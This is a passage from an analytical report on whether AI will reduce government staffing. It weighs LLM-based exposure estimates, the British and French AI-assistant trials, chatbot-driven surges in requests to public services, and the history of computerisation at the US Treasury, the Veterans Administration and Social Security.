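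Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the civil service rated 71 tasks from ten of the jobs, and their average ratings closely matched the models' averages, with a correlation of 0.89. The specialists disagreed a great deal with one another, scoring 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the eight models scored 0.67 across the full set of tasks. The close match between the averages does not show that the ratings are accurate, because nobody had AI perform the tasks and both sets of ratings could be wrong in the same way.

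Other research finds the same weakness. Ledingham and colleagues cite a study by Yin and colleagues, who ran the Eloundou instructions word for word through three leading models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) instead measures how well AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Its occupation scores correlate at about 0.92 with Eloundou's, but among tasks that do not need physical work, the correlation drops to around 0.4. Much of the apparent agreement between exposure measures is therefore about which jobs need physical work, which is little help in comparing office jobs.

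Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) treats the rating instructions, the weights and the credit for tasks that need extra software as choices, and reports how the conclusions change with them. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) goes further and argues that a model's unaided opinion is not a valid measurement. In its tests, models received news reports of real AI deployments and summaries of academic research before giving a rating. Disagreement between runs at different randomness settings then fell below 1.6%, though the more consistent ratings could still be wrong.

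The obvious check would be to have AI systems do realistic government tasks and score the results. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for such tests in 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. No benchmark met all their criteria, which were to cover whole processes, use realistic public-sector tasks, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy.

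Exposure estimates also rise with newer models. Ledingham and colleagues had earlier versions of two of their models, Llama and Amazon's Nova Lite, rate about 93,000 of the same tasks. The older versions' ratings were about 0.1 lower on average (0.34 against 0.44 for Llama, and 0.31 against 0.42 for Nova). The jobs that looked most exposed also changed more between older and newer versions of a model than between current models from two providers. The researchers consider the rise consistent with AI getting better, but some of it may only mean that newer models rate more generously, and the test cannot separate the two.

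A forecaster should still treat 36.3% as a low estimate of what AI can technically do. It describes the AI of late 2025 and early 2026, and the human specialists rated the tasks slightly higher than the models did. Job adverts also tend to leave out routine paperwork, because managers write them to attract applicants. Correcting for these problems would not make exposure a better guide to how many hours AI will save, because the raters were told to estimate the share of a task's content that AI could perform, not how long a person would need to check the result.

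### The Tony Blair Institute and Alan Turing Institute estimates

Two British estimates from 2024 still feature in arguments about government jobs. One of them, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), estimates that more than 40% of public-sector workers' tasks could be partly automated, which would save a fifth of their time. The estimate covers teachers, nurses and council staff as well as civil servants, and includes sensors and robots as well as software.

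The institute excluded professions that are short of staff, which reduced the saving to a sixth. A sixth of the £240 billion public-sector wage bill is £40 billion, close to the £41 billion a year that the institute reported before costs. A sixth of nearly six million workers is about a million posts. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) reports that the institute's paper put the loss at around 1.15 million jobs over two decades. These conversions assume that the government uses every hour saved to cut the payroll. The institute presented that as one option for ministers, alongside spending the savings on more frontline staff.

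Critics mostly attacked the method. The institute's researchers had decided that having experts rate individual tasks would be too much work, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge roughly 20,000 tasks from O\*NET. In 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, the linguist Emily Bender compared this to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) reports the institute's reply that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results" and had built on earlier academic work.

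Card made more useful objections in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*. The institute used no human ratings and published too little detail for anyone to repeat the exercise. He also doubted that experts would have done much better, because tasks are hard to judge out of context and new tools tend to change them. Ledingham and colleagues largely answer the complaint about openness by publishing their instructions and comparing eight models with human raters. They only partly answer the point about context, because a job advert gives more context than a line in a database but much less than watching someone do the job.

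The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, estimated in *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) that central government handles about a billion transactions with the public each year across some 400 services. About 143 million of them are complex but repetitive, and the researchers rated 84% of those as highly automatable. Saving an average of one minute on each complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year.

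This estimate is closer to what a staffing forecast needs because it counts cases. But the one minute saved per transaction is an illustration, and the result depends entirely on it. Saving one minute would free 1,200 person-years, about 0.2% of the civil service, while saving ten would free 12,000, or 2.3%. Jonathan Bright, who leads the Turing Institute's work on AI for public services, told *Computer Weekly* that accurate and responsible automation would take a lot of work.

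Similar percentages in this field often measure different things. The Blair Institute's 40% is the share of tasks that AI could partly automate, while the 36.3% from Ledingham and colleagues is a share of task content. BABL AI's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* describes another British study, which found that generative AI could support 41% of public-sector working time, with 38% for frontline staff and 47% for others. Supporting a task may save a minute or an hour, so the similarity of the three figures is not evidence that any of them is right.

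Monetary estimates differ more. In answer to a parliamentary question, the government put the gain from AI for the civil service at £4.8 billion a year, compared with the £7.5 billion of exposed salary. In *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025), Connected by Data could find no published report of the analysis behind the government's figure, so outsiders can't check how many minutes per case the analysis assumed.

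## How much staff time does AI free, and where does that time go?

Government office workers who use an AI assistant mostly report that it saves them up to an hour a day. Nearly all the published figures are the workers' own estimates, and very few come from clerks who process claims. In the trials, each person saved a little time and usually spent it on other work, which helps explain why savings of this size seldom eliminate a post.

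### The British Copilot trials

From October to December 2024, 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure is based on users' own estimates, not timed work. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they picked a range for their daily saving, and the evaluators averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. About one in six noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

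The survey had no comparison group, and people who liked the tool were probably more likely to answer. If the 12,885 licence holders who did not answer saved no time, the average falls to about nine minutes. The true average is presumably between that and the reported figure. The survey also has little data on the most junior clerical grade, from which only 14 people replied.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which took part in the same trial, surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day (DWP, 2026). Without statistical controls the estimate was 10 minutes, and almost all of the difference came from adjusting for people's interest in AI. The evaluators reason that AI enthusiasts spend longer on tasks such as searching and editing, so a raw comparison understates how much time Copilot saves them. But they measured that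 interest near the end of the trial, when using Copilot may already have changed it, so the adjustment could have made the estimate less accurate rather than more.

DWP's 19 minutes a day is the average of its separate estimates of the time saved on eight routine tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information. Together they add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users reported saving over an hour. Both groups' figures were self-reported, and DWP gave licences only to head-office staff who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them. Nobody working in a Jobcentre, where DWP meets claimants, had one.

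The most careful study is *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which covers a smaller pilot at the Department for Business and Trade. The department gave roughly 30% of its 1,000 licences to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. For a week in November 2024, users recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department analysed 300 diaries covering 1,424 tasks. The evaluators counted time as a loss when users discarded the output or did the task only because Copilot was available.

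The correction cut the average saving on summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Generating images went from saving an hour and a half to adding half an hour. Weighting each task's average by how often it appears in the diaries gives a saving of roughly 55 minutes a day per diarist before the correction and 25 minutes after it. The corrected figure is close to the 26 minutes reported in the cross-government survey, but that survey made no such correction, so the agreement is partly luck.

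The department also timed six people using Copilot and five working without it, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 |
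| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 |

With so few people, the differences could come from who happened to be in each group. Still, these are the only results in the three British evaluations from work that was both timed and marked. Only the first row clearly counts as substitution. Slides took less time with AI but were much worse. Email took about the same time with or without AI, although the DWP regression had put it among the largest savings.

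The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it collected little data on the question. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement either.

### France

France later tested its own AI assistant, deploying 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, according to *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) by DITP, the directorate in charge of public-service reform. DITP's behavioural science team evaluated the trial. The Straits Times reported that the assistant cut the time spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%, but did not say whether anyone had timed the work.

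These percentages apply to particular tasks, so they shrink when spread over a whole job. For an official who spends a quarter of the week writing and a tenth of it summarising, the saving is 4.6% of working time, or about 20 minutes a day. This estimate is for a newer tool than the British one and is a little below the British figure. The wider rollout mentioned earlier began on 16 June 2026 and covers about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026).

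In a French trial that began in October 2023, about 1,000 volunteers used generative AI to draft replies to online comments about public services. The average time to reply fell from seven days to three, according to DINUM, the state's digital directorate. As with benefit claims, the shorter wait doesn't show that each reply takes less staff time.

### What public-sector workers report

The trials cover people whose employers gave them a tool. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports how a much wider group was already using AI. It draws on a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Of these, 74% had used some form of AI at work and 68% had used generative AI such as ChatGPT.

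| | UK | US | EU | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used generative AI at work | 55% | 70% | 65% | 84% |
| Say their organisation has adopted AI | 36% | 32% | 19% | just over 50% |

The gap between the two rows makes it hard to budget for savings. Staff who use a chatbot on their own may well save time, but their managers cannot see how much or count on it continuing. DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail* (2026) found a similar situation in France, where 55% of the public employees it surveyed said they used AI tools outside the official framework and only 31% said their employer had trained them.

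About 80% of generative AI users in the four-region survey said it made them more productive, and 67% said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work. Only 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. Esnaashari and colleagues treat the 29% figure as a reason to doubt how much AI has really changed in their summary, but as a sign that higher demands are absorbing the time in their discussion. The regional split is more informative about staffing than either interpretation. Fewer than 20% of users in the UK, EU and US reported higher expectations, compared with more than half in South Africa. An employer that cuts posts because AI saves time has to ask more of the remaining staff, and most Western public employers had apparently not begun to do so in early 2025.

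The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. More than half of the sample worked in education or health, and 8% worked in legislation and governance. The survey is therefore better evidence that AI use has spread than of how much it has spread among administrative staff. Users mostly used AI for emails, documents and reports, and in every profession they used it least for work done directly with the public.

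### From minutes to posts

If the 26-minute saving is right, it is 5.9% of the 7.4-hour (444-minute) day that British civil servants commonly work. Seventeen people would then free up 442 minutes between them, almost one person's full day. If non-respondents saved nothing, the average is nearer nine minutes, and it takes 49 people to free up about the same time.

To free one post, the remaining work of seventeen people has to fit into sixteen jobs, and whether it does depends on how the work is organised. In a claims office where 170 staff all draw from one queue, anyone who finishes a claim early starts the next one, so at the end of the year the office can leave ten posts empty and still get through the same number of claims. In a ministry where 170 people work in teams of six, each team saves about a third of a post. To free a whole post, a manager must merge the work of three teams, so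 that the person who knows pensions law also covers, say, fisheries. Many managers will reasonably conclude that this isn't worth doing to save one salary.

The trials have mostly covered the second kind of office. In the cross-government survey, savings were above 29 minutes in the upper-middle grades, where people tend to have their own subjects, and DWP left out its Jobcentres. The best-documented time savings are therefore among the hardest to pool.

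Even in an office with a single queue, some of the time AI saves cannot be put to use. A telephone line that must answer within three minutes needs enough staff for its busiest hour, so time saved at four in the afternoon does not reduce the number needed for the peak at ten. Small savings are also hard to use. The cross-government trial found a saving of nine minutes on communication tasks such as arranging meetings, and nine minutes before the next meeting is too short to start a difficult file.

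AI tools also take up staff time for training, support and correcting errors, and official estimates may miss some of it. The French inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA found in *AI and the public administration* (2026) that the state's standard method for valuing AI projects does not account for indirect costs, a project's life cycle, or whether it can be scaled up.

### Where the time goes

Most people spend the time they save on more work. In DWP's survey, 89% of those who saved time said they had used it for other tasks, and around 60% had used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. Some told interviewers they had taken on extra projects or finally got to jobs that were important but never urgent. At the Department for Business and Trade, a few used the time for training or a lunchtime walk.

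None of this is waste, but very little of it reduces the work an agency must do. An official who writes a better briefing in the same number of hours has improved the output, but this does not count as substitution under the definition used here. It might become substitution if ministers noticed the improvement and decided they would accept the old standard of briefing with one fewer official.

Checking takes another share of the time freed. Nearly everyone DWP interviewed reviewed Copilot's output before using it, and one user who went back to confirm that some search results were relevant felt it would have been better to do the job by hand. In the Business and Trade diaries, checking took less time than usual for about half of the emails but more time for 30% of the slide decks. Some 22% of diarists had found false information presented as fact in the tool's output. The job redesigns by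 Ledingham and colleagues also moved hours from administration to assurance, although a language model produced those redesigns.

In agencies that handle claims, the likeliest destination is the backlog. Take the example office from earlier, which receives a million claims a year, spends 1.5 hours on each and has 1,000 staff. If its hours per claim fall by 5.9%, the same staff can decide about 62,000 more claims a year. If the office also has 200,000 old claims waiting, it will need all of its staff for more than three years before it runs out of work for them. During that time the substitution is real, and headcount doesn't move at all. (The shrinking backlog is itself a sign that can be watched.)

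### The work that citizens' AI creates

The public has AI as well. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected the 84 AI-assisted surges in requests mentioned earlier. They searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government for cases in which the extra demand strained the service. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected, and the researchers kept a case only if it passed three tests:

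- There was a plausible way for AI to make the request cheaper, such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or other good sources showed that demand had changed.
- The government, or a reputable outside source, had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases that passed. In 87% of cases, people used a chatbot to write legal-sounding text and then submitted it by hand. There was no evidence yet of software agents filling in government websites on their own.

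The most useful finding for staffing is that the requests became more complex more often than they became more numerous. The researchers coded 90% of cases as a rise in complexity and 60% as a rise in volume, with half showing both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Longer submissions add hours to each case, which offsets time that officials save with their own tools, and a count of cases would miss this extra work.

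The method cannot measure the size of the effect. The search looked only for affected services, so the 84 it found do not show what share of all services is affected. Only 25 have figures for volume over time, and in some of those volume was rising before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and his co-authors claim no causal effect, but argue that any other explanation would have to account for many separate officials making the same mistake. Those officials are not so independent, because they read the same news about chatbots and it is more comfortable to blame a backlog on AI than on understaffing. Other biases lead to undercounting. Officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a letter but not in a form with short fields, and the data omit any surge that nobody has publicly attributed to AI.

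A 6.2% rise in cases cancels a 5.9% fall in hours per case. Some German social courts reported 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and attributed the rise largely to AI-generated claims. To handle the extra cases with the same staff, they would have to cut hours per case by 35%.

AI will probably add more work to benefit offices through appeals than through claims. A claim is usually a structured form, and each person can make only a limited number. An appeal is free text with money at stake, and until recently the effort of writing one put many people off. Schmitz and colleagues found that German claimants now challenge costly refusals more often because it has become easy, with no evidence that they win more often. In the example office, a 5.9% saving on claims frees 59 posts. Another 400 staff there handle appeals, so a 15% rise in appeals would require 60 more, offsetting the saving.

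Governments responded to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases. They used AI tools of their own in 21, added obstacles such as fees and access limits in 14, and made small changes to the service's design in 13. The researchers expect such obstacles to contain most surges, as they have before, and do not foresee operational collapse. The obstacles work quickly, but they also keep out people with good claims, especially poorer people. A government that protects its staff savings this way shifts part of the burden onto the public.

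### Agents that handle whole cases

Everything above concerns assistants, which speed up parts of a person's job. The argument for much larger savings is that AI agents can handle a case from start to finish. If an agent closes a claim without any official opening it, staff have one fewer claim to process. This largely removes the problem of pooling scattered minutes saved by seventeen different people.

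The argument is sound, and an agent can save as much time as an assistant by closing relatively few cases. An agent will presumably get the simple claims first. If those take officials 45 minutes each, half the average, an agent that closes 12% of the example office's claims saves as many hours as an assistant that saves every official 26 minutes.

If the agent closes a larger share of claims, say 40%, it removes 300,000 hours of work, or 200 posts. That is only 20% of the staff, because the remaining claims are harder and average two hours each. If officials recheck one in ten of the agent's decisions, that takes up 20 of those posts. If one decision in twenty also leads to an appeal that would not otherwise have happened, the office needs another 80 people, which cuts the net saving to 100 posts. An agent's error rate and people's willingness to accept a machine's decision can matter as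 much as how many cases it closes.

There is little evidence that governments are achieving this. Schmitz et al. cite work showing that some countries already let AI handle routine cases on its own. They think wider use could drastically increase the number of cases processed, partly because official procedures tend to be written down in unusual detail, but they say deployment on that scale has no precedent. Where governments in their data used AI to cope with a surge, it nearly always handled a single step, such as spotting forged medical certificates. Laws in many countries restrict automated decisions, and a system allowed to approve claims but not refuse them would leave the contested ones to officials.

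The Copilot trials support a saving of a few per cent of staff time in head offices, most of which staff have so far put into other work. They offer no evidence either way on how many cases an AI agent could close in a benefits office, because they tested an office assistant from late 2024 that only responded to typed requests, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

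## What happened to staffing when government offices were computerised?

From the 1950s onwards, governments moved whole steps of clerical work, including filing, calculating and payments, from officials to computers. The first projects eliminated many tasks but few jobs, partly because staff were needed to run the computers. A much larger cut came in the 1980s, when the US Social Security Administration (SSA) shed a fifth of its staff. SSA had linked about half of that cut to automation and procedural changes, and it completed the cut on time even though its main software project ran years late.

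### The first computers

US federal agencies had 524 computers in 1960 and about 1,000 two years later, according to the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment* (1962), a record of congressional hearings. In *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*, the government economists Paschell and Willis (1958) expected computers to displace clerks who sorted and filed records or ran adding and billing machines. They thought clerks whose work needed judgement or contact with people, such as claims clerks and secretaries, were the least likely to be displaced. They wrote the bulletin for the Bureau of Labor Statistics as a careers guide, largely paid for by the Veterans Administration, and advised readers that office work remained a reasonable choice. They forecast that clerical employment would grow more slowly, but expected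 little effect for several years.

Computers were expected to affect staffing only after a delay, because of the way organisations bought and introduced them. A large employer spent months studying whether to buy a computer, and then had to plan the changeover and train staff. Most then ran the old and new systems side by side for several months, sometimes for more than a year, with clerks still doing some or all of the computer's work by the old method. This phase took more staff hours than before.

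The Treasury told the 1962 hearings that in its first six years with computers, from July 1956 to June 1962, the machines affected operations that employed 3,000 to 3,500 people, under 5% of its staff. About 46% of these people moved to other jobs, 30% moved to the new computer operations, and 14% left through attrition (resignation, retirement or death). The Treasury dismissed the remaining 10%, or 300 to 350 people.

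The Treasury also hired 1,200 other people for computer work. With the clerks who transferred, that made 2,100 to 2,250 computer jobs, or about two for every three people in the old operations. The net reduction was about 1,000 posts. The affected staff were less than 5% of the Treasury's total, so it must have employed at least 60,000 people. The computers therefore reduced its staff by at most 1.7% in six years, or under 0.3% a year.

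Many of the 1,200 were presumably key-punch operators, who typed data onto cards for the machines, because the Treasury filled nearly 90% of its other computer posts from its existing staff. Replacing a filing clerk with a key-punch operator changes the clerical task but does not eliminate clerical work. The figures come from officials who wanted to reassure a committee worried about job security, and do not account for workload. If the Treasury was handling more cheques and tax returns by 1962, the computers had also let it avoid hiring extra staff, an effect the figures do not show.

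To avoid dismissals, the Treasury froze permanent hiring in the affected offices and used temporary staff during the changeover. The temporary hiring of US tax examiners in 2026 might also be preparation for automation, but an ordinary hiring freeze would produce the same pattern.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury's tax agency, was among the offices that computerised. Riche and Alliston studied the first stages for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (1963). The process was far from complete a generation later. The General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned in *Tax Administration* (1997) that modernisation could eliminate or redesign thousands of IRS jobs over the next several years. Many of those jobs involved processing tax returns, which the agency still received on paper. The IRS again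 chose to offer staff transfers to new jobs, including resolving taxpayers' problems by telephone.

### How long a computer took to pay for itself

The Veterans Administration ordered a large computer for its life insurance work in October 1957. By September 1960 it had moved 3.7 million accounts in Philadelphia onto the new system. It then found that the machine could not also handle the accounts from its offices in Denver and St Paul, and that each conversion would interrupt service to policyholders for five days or more. Under the agency's new plan, the project would not recover its costs until fiscal 1965, more than seven years after the order. After that, the agency expected to save about 17% of the cost of running the insurance programme.

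Its cost projections also separate the effect of the computer from the effect of a falling workload, which few agencies do. The number of policies was expected to fall from 6.4 million in 1959 to 5.3 million in 1970, which would have reduced annual costs by $3.9 million even without the computer. The computer was expected to reduce them by another $3.5 million. Crediting it with the whole $7.4 million would make its effect look more than twice as large as projected.

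A smaller computer at the agency's headquarters took 37 months to cover its costs, against a forecast of 18. But it then saved $76,656 a year in operators' pay, including reduced overtime, against a forecast of $46,795, even though the workload grew by 23%.

### How forecasts for clerical work fared

Some writers in the early 1960s were far more alarmed than Paschell and Willis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Implications of Automation and Other Technological Developments* (1963), an annotated bibliography, includes an article in which Ben Seligman predicted 8 to 10 million unemployed by the end of the decade. Donald Michael expected automation to cause unemployment in most occupations within 20 years.

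Hunt and Hunt (1986) concluded that the dire predictions for clerical workers had not come true. Clerical work instead took a growing share of all US jobs. Their review, *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, was written for the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation. The figures below up to 1958 come from Paschell and Willis, and the last comes from Hunt and Hunt, who may define clerical work slightly differently.

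| Year | Clerical workers among all US workers |
|---|---|
| 1910 | 1 in 20 |
| 1940 | 1 in 10 |
| 1950 | 1 in 8 |
| 1958 | 1 in 7 |
| 1980 | 1 in 5 |

The share rose almost in a straight line from 1940 to 1970 and only slightly more slowly in the 1970s. Paschell and Willis were therefore right that clerical employment would keep growing, but the slowdown they expected did not appear until the 1970s, about two decades after the Census Bureau installed its first computer in 1951. The number of clerical workers did not clearly fall until 1981–82, three decades after the installation.

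Even that fall was hard to interpret, because it came just as microcomputers reached offices but also during the deepest recession since the 1930s. Hunt and Hunt note that clerical employment had kept rising in the 1975 recession while total employment fell, so the drop in 1982 was unusual. They could not test whether computers had caused it, because nobody had figures for how much equipment clerks used or how much work they produced.

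These figures cover the whole economy, including banks and insurers. Within government, clerical numbers could fall much faster than total staff. SSA's field offices, the local branches where people apply for benefits, lost 1,942 clerical staff, or 19%, between October 1982 and September 1984, according to GAO's *Social Security* (1986). The whole agency lost only 5% of its employees in the seven years after 1977, when its staff peaked at 88,257.

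The British civil service had a similar shift much later, while its total staff grew. The share of staff in the two most junior grades fell by about a third between 2016 and 2026, as described earlier, but the number of people in them fell by only about 14%, or 1.5% a year. The loss of clerical work was smaller still, because grade inflation moved some of it into higher grades.

### The Social Security plan of 1985

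In 1985 the White House budget office told SSA to cut its staff by 17,006 full-time equivalents, or 21%, between fiscal 1985 and fiscal 1990. That is about 3.9% a year, twice the rate of the present Dutch plan and somewhat below New Zealand's. SSA said it would rely on attrition and service would not suffer. It listed seven sources of staff savings, but within about two years GAO had found problems or delays with most of them.

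| Source of saving | Planned FTE | Position in 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Modernization Project | 5,325 | Late, with no completion date |
| Changes in the 1985 and 1986 budgets | 3,602 | First-year savings 24% below budget |
| Further system and procedural changes | 3,279 | 2,300 not tied to any specific change |
| Review of field offices | 2,000 | Dropped |
| Fewer support staff | 1,200 | Analysis of their work unfinished |
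| More claims approved in local offices | 1,000 | Estimate reduced to about 400 |
| Efficiency reviews and contracting out | 600 | Reviews not due to finish until 1988 |

By March 1986 SSA had abandoned the field office saving and most of the saving from local approvals, which removed 2,600 FTE from the savings it had identified. SSA had not linked another 2,300 to any particular change, so almost 30% of the planned savings had no identified source. SSA had also made the plan conditional on the computers arriving on schedule, Congress making no major changes to the law, and workloads matching its projections.

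The Claims Modernization Project was the largest item. Under the old system, a claims representative interviewed the applicant and wrote the answers on paper forms. A data review technician checked and coded the forms, and a transcriber typed the codes into the central computer. The new system would let the representative type in the answers during the interview and would check them automatically. SSA expected to need 3,750 fewer technicians, 1,250 fewer claims clerks and 325 fewer transcribers. It based these estimates on a study of two field offices, done before either had the system.

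### Why the first year went well

SSA's staff fell by about 2,240 FTE in fiscal 1985, against a planned 1,913. Counting overtime and temporary workers too, the agency used 4,089 fewer work-years (one person's paid hours for a full year) than in 1984. New computer systems accounted for only 345 of these, or 8%, though SSA had budgeted for them to save 611. Procedural changes, such as a simpler way to recheck whether people still qualified for benefits, saved 1,178 work-years of a budgeted 1,272.

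SSA's forecast of the total saving from procedural changes was only 7% out, partly because large overestimates and underestimates offset each other. SSA expected to save 62 work-years by changing how it issued Social Security numbers, but saved 2. It expected to save 78 through better enforcement of the rules on earnings, and saved 178. A forecaster can rely on errors offsetting each other to some extent when an agency plans many small changes, but not when one project accounts for nearly a third of the saving.

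SSA could absorb the shortfall in savings from systems and procedures because it had less work than expected. It had budgeted 1,483 work-years to answer questions about a new tax on benefits and needed only 452. Processing claims took 1,184 fewer work-years than budgeted. Together, these differences were four times the shortfall. The government had also suspended its reviews of whether existing claimants were still disabled, which further reduced the workload.

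Political decisions changed staffing at the Social Security Administration (SSA) more than its new systems did. Congress funded 1,000 extra full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) in December 1985. Three months later, an automatic deficit-reduction law forced SSA to cut 1,180 FTE, more than three times the number its new systems had saved in all of 1985.

### The pilots and the delays

SSA tested the claims system from early 1985 in its York, Pennsylvania, and Baltimore, Maryland, offices, with about 40 terminals in each. GAO's *ADP Systems* (1987) reports that the workload of data review technicians fell by about 40%, which supported the plan. But the time claims representatives spent on each claim rose by 18% in York and fell by 24% in Baltimore. The simple average, a 3% fall, would be a poor basis for a national forecast.

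SSA's test report attributed part of the difference to York's highly structured workflow, which the new system had apparently disrupted. One official told GAO that the whole process might take longer because the representative now had to both interview the applicant and enter the data. In that case, some of the technicians' work had moved to better-paid colleagues instead of disappearing. SSA extended the pilot to 18 more offices but gave each only three terminals, too few to settle the question.

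The software was due in 1986. In October 1986 SSA published an update that moved the date to mid-1987. That same month, the project manager told GAO that he no longer had a completion date. The agency had also postponed the last of its new terminals from September 1987 to November 1988. By then it had spent over $400 million in five years on modernising its computers. Its managers stopped basing staff cuts on the 1985 plan and decided on cuts one year at a time.

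Staff numbers had fallen by about 4,500 by the spring of 1987, mostly through attrition, and SSA completed the full reduction on schedule in 1990. GAO's *Social Security Downsizing* (1991) estimated savings of $1.9 billion over the six years and projected a further $600 million a year.

According to the journalist Dayen of *The American Prospect*, one reason the staff cuts did not wait for the new systems was that SSA paid for staff and computers from the same administrative budget, so lower staff costs helped to pay for the systems. Ministers usually describe such plans the other way round, with automation making the job cuts possible.

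### What happened to people claiming benefits

SSA's service looked better after the first year of cuts. The clearest improvement was in Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. The average time to process a disability claim for it fell from 71 days in fiscal 1984 to 58 days in 1985. SSA also processed other claims faster, and more backlogs shrank than grew. Union representatives and field staff in the Philadelphia region told GAO that office waiting times had risen, that errors had increased, and that managers favoured the more visible kinds of work. They could give no specific evidence, but SSA could not disprove the claim about waiting times because it did not systematically measure them.

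By 1991 the results were more mixed. GAO found that payment accuracy was stable, clients were still satisfied, and overall service was at or near its earlier level. SSA had encouraged people to make appointments and claim by telephone, and had improved its field office computers. But processing times and unfinished work had increased, morale had fallen, and the new national telephone line had problems. Some offices were also short of staff because people had left regardless of where they were needed.

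The deterioration was clear a year later. SSA took 59 days to process SSI disability claims in 1982 and more than twice as long by 1992, according to GAO (1994), which attributed the increase partly to a growing workload and the 20% cut in staff but didn't separate their effects. A forecaster who judged the plan by its first-year figures would have concluded that SSA could manage easily with fewer people.

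Sydney Gordon, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, studied how the cuts affected people who never filed a claim. Dayen reports that she compared counties whose field offices lost different proportions of their staff between 1985 and 1990. Where staff fell by 10%, enrolment fell by 0.06% in ordinary Social Security and by about 0.32% in SSI. She estimates that 79,027 eligible people nationally went without benefits (47,285 in Social Security and 31,742 in SSI), or 8.6 for each field office post lost.

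The estimate is consistent with Gordon's percentages. A 20% staff cut would lower Social Security enrolment by 0.12%, and 0.12% of the 39 million beneficiaries in 1990 is about 47,000. It is less certain that the cuts caused the lower enrolment. Attrition varied between offices for reasons unrelated to claimants, which makes the comparison reasonably fair, and Gordon adjusted for population growth and local unemployment. However, staff may have left faster in places where other changes also affected claims.

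If Gordon is right, the cuts lowered SSA's workload by discouraging some of the people it was meant to serve. Backlogs and average processing times don't count these people. The effect was five times as large for SSI, where claimants need more help from staff, as for the old-age pension, which nearly everyone knows about. An agency can therefore keep its hours per claim and waiting times steady after a cut and still serve fewer of the people it should.

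### Why the staff forecast held when the automation forecast failed

In early 1986, a forecaster could have correctly predicted SSA's staff numbers for 1990 by asking who set the staff ceiling and whether enough people left each year to meet it without dismissals. This required no knowledge of computers. A forecaster who relied on the software project's delays would have wrongly predicted that SSA would miss its staffing target.

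Announced targets may not be met. The British government dropped its plan to cut 91,000 posts within months, and the Dutch programme of 2007 replaced about half of the posts it removed. SSA's cut lasted because the White House budget office capped the agency's staff every year, under two presidents of the same party. Pressure to reduce the federal deficit also helped keep staff numbers down.

Automation may still have contributed to the cut. SSA installed terminals in its roughly 1,200 field offices between 1987 and 1990, and GAO listed the better computers among the reasons service held up as well as it did. SSA's plan attributed 5,325 FTE of savings to the claims project and 3,279 to further system and procedural changes. Together these make up 51% of the planned total, which is a rough upper limit on automation's share. In 1985, new systems achieved 56% of their expected saving. At that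 rate, the claims project would have accounted for about 3,000 posts, or 18% of the cut. Because the project was so late, the true figure for 1990 could well be lower.

Simpler procedures, less work than expected, longer waits, and people not filing claims could have closed the rest of the gap. SSA could not say how much each contributed because it had no reliable standards for how long its work should take. GAO found that this also weakened the agency's case for more staff in its 1992 budget.

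The SSA case is a reason to estimate the fall in staff and the fall in hours per case separately. The two will move together in some years, but in the 1980s the fall in staff depended mostly on a budget ceiling, while the fall in hours per case depended mostly on a software project.

### Where AI may differ from those systems

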